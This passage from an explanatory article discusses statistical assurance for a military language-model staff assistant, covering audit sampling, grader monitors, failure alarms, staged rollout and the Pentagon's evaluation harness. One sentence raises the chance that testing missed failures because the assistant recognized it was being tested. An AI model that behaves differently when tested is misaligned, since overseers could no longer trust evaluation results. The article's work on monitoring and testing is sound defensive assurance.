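Once officers use the assistant, a request can add to the evidence only if a person or an automated system checks the reply. Suppose the headquarters audits a random 1% of the year's million requests. At the tolerable rate, those 10,000 requests would contain 0.1 failures on average. Even if the assistant failed at ten times the tolerable rate, more than a third of such audits would find no failures.

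An automated grader therefore has to screen nearly every reply, with clerks checking what it flags. At one false alarm per 1,000 replies, the clerks would spend about 17 hours a year checking. If a year passes without a confirmed false claim, and the grader's sensitivity is still at least 94%, the upper bound falls to about 1 in 25,000 record requests. The headquarters can add the clean trials from before release if the version hasn't changed. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) similarly uses test results for an aircraft system as starting values, then updates them with measurements from operation. This method requires an argument that the tests represented actual operations.

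The quality of the log limits what the headquarters can conclude. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, a log that records failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even if the assessor tries to be conservative. The article recommends recording the software version with each decision and judging the decision by a rule that doesn't depend on the monitor's score.

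The article also discusses monitors that intervene. If a car brakes and no crash follows, that doesn't prove the braking was necessary. Similarly, if the grader blocks a suspicious reply before an officer reads it, the headquarters should keep the reply and compare it with the log. Otherwise it can't accurately count the assistant's failures or the grader's false alarms.

Monitoring should also detect changes in the failure rate. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes an alarm as a statistic that the tester updates after each interaction and a threshold that limits false alarms. For the staff assistant, the alarm could go off after three confirmed false claims within seven days. At the tolerable rate, it would go off about once in six years. If the rate rose tenfold, it would usually go off within a month.

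Xie suggests responding to an alarm with measures such as human review, a fallback system or suspending a feature, and warns that the old guarantees may no longer hold after the alarm. The Department of Defense's AI test manual similarly requires programs to set criteria for retesting the systems it covers after fielding, and requires testers to support the ability to return those systems to an earlier version or a safer mode.

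### Letting use grow with the evidence

In staged fielding, a few people use the system first and others join as evidence of safe use accumulates. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes managing the rollout so that the risk of an accident stays acceptable at each stage.

A new use with no past requests to replay, such as drafting evacuation plans, could start with the pilot group described earlier, whose 3,000 clean requests give an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000. If the headquarters can tolerate three expected false claims per stage at the current upper bound, the next stage can have another 3,000 requests and the one after that 6,000, doubling each time as long as every request is clean. After seven such stages, the total passes the 299,572 clean requests needed for an upper bound of 1 in 100,000.

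Progress is much slower if even one failure would be serious. An assessor who initially considers every failure rate equally likely would, after n clean requests, give the next m requests a chance of

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

of being clean too. To keep that chance at 95%, each stage can add only about a nineteenth of the requests so far. Getting from 3,000 to 299,572 would then take 90 stages instead of seven.

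New groups of officers may also send different requests, so evidence from earlier groups counts only partly. In Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues' driverless-car example, more evidence from the old context soon stopped adding much confidence.

Releasing a language model in stages is useful even after a long test, because the test may be wrong. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) argue that a risk estimate should include the possibility of such errors, and cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples. Strigini (2025) gives an example where 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most 1 accident in 10 million flights and the other 10% have 1 in 100 flights. Without further evidence, a passenger on a new airliner model faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per flight, nearly all of it from the models that the certifiers got wrong.

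Suppose the headquarters likewise sees a 10% chance that its test missed something basic, perhaps because the assistant recognized it, and that the true rate is then 1 in 100 record requests:

0.9 × 1 in 10,000 + 0.1 × 1 in 100 ≈ 1 in 900

Another 40,000 trials of the same kind would hardly reduce the 10% doubt. But if clerks check the first 500 real record requests, which is about two days' use, and find no false claims, the doubt falls below 0.1%. A short period of carefully checked use can therefore rule out a gross error that a much longer test would miss.

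The main objection to staged fielding is that some failures are too severe to learn from in use. Smaller stages reduce the number of failures but don't make any one of them less harmful. If a false claim about an ammunition certificate could get someone killed, the headquarters can't accept the first one as a source of data. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) notes that, for catastrophic failures, operators effectively collect only failure-free data, and therefore recommends conservative inference. The headquarters could have the assistant answer real certificate requests while a clerk does the actual work and officers never see the assistant's replies. This would provide realistic evidence without the danger, but it wouldn't show how officers respond to the assistant.

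### Reporting what the test established

If the assistant passes, the headquarters could report the result like this:

> Version 4 made no confirmed false claim in 40,000 record requests drawn at random from last year's log. With 95% confidence, its rate of false claims on such requests is at most 1 in 10,000. This bound assumes that requests from different conversations fail independently, that the assistant behaved in the test as it would in use, and that the 60 known false claims resemble any that the grader missed. The result does not cover new uses or later versions.

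A reader can challenge each assumption. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that assuming independent trials can matter a great deal. If an assessor doubts that assumption, their confidence grows more slowly as clean trials accumulate, reaches a maximum and can then fall toward zero. One interpretation is that a very long clean run may start to look like the same easy trial repeated many times.

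Some plans can't demonstrate the limit they set. The stricter limit of 1 in 20 million, for example, would take about 60 million clean requests to demonstrate. The headquarters should report the rate it did demonstrate, about 1 in 100,000 of all requests, and state that this is 200 times the limit. Calling the assistant "compliant on the basis of expert judgment" would hide that gap.

The headquarters can still act on the result. It could narrow the permitted use, for example by not letting the assistant handle ammunition certificates. It could also make a false claim less harmful by having ordinary software show, beside each reply, which records the assistant opened.

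A third option is for a clerk to check every certificate. At a minute each, 2,000 certificates a year would take about 33 hours. To close a 200-fold gap, the clerk would have to catch at least 199 out of 200 false claims. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 598 planted false claims with none missed, which is much more practical than testing the assistant 60 million times.

### The test infrastructure the Pentagon is seeking

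GenAI.mil, a real system like the staff assistant, attracted more than 1.7 million users in its first nine months, and its new ChatGPT service is for planning, policy, logistics and administration (Military Times, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*, 2026). If each user sent one request a day, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean about 17 failures a day.

Testing time is also short. According to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, the Pentagon's AI strategy requires adoption of leading models within 30 days of release. In that time, the staff assistant would receive about 8,200 record requests, enough for an upper bound on the failure rate of only about 1 in 2,700. The replay-based plan could fit within the 30 days if the search started immediately and the graders and logs were ready.

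The evaluation harness that the Defense Innovation Unit requested in March 2026 would provide some of this infrastructure. The program, called MYSTIC DEPOT, is a joint effort with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing*, 2026). The harness would run and score tests, produce reports, and monitor models continuously. It must work on unclassified and classified systems, including ones with no outside network connection.

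Several of the requested features match parts of the staff assistant's plan. The harness would reproducibly simulate "operational stress and network degradation," which a test of time-outs needs. Its adversarial prompts would support the search, and its tests of human-AI teams would help show whether clerks catch the assistant's mistakes.

The request also covers methods for creating benchmarks. ExecutiveGov reports that these should resist gaming, adapt as models change, have clear scoring criteria and use open models to set fair baselines. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* says the department lacks standardized, enforceable benchmarks for AI safety, especially for open-ended uses.

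Press accounts of the request mention no maximum failure rate, confidence level or sample of real requests, so each program would probably have to supply these itself.
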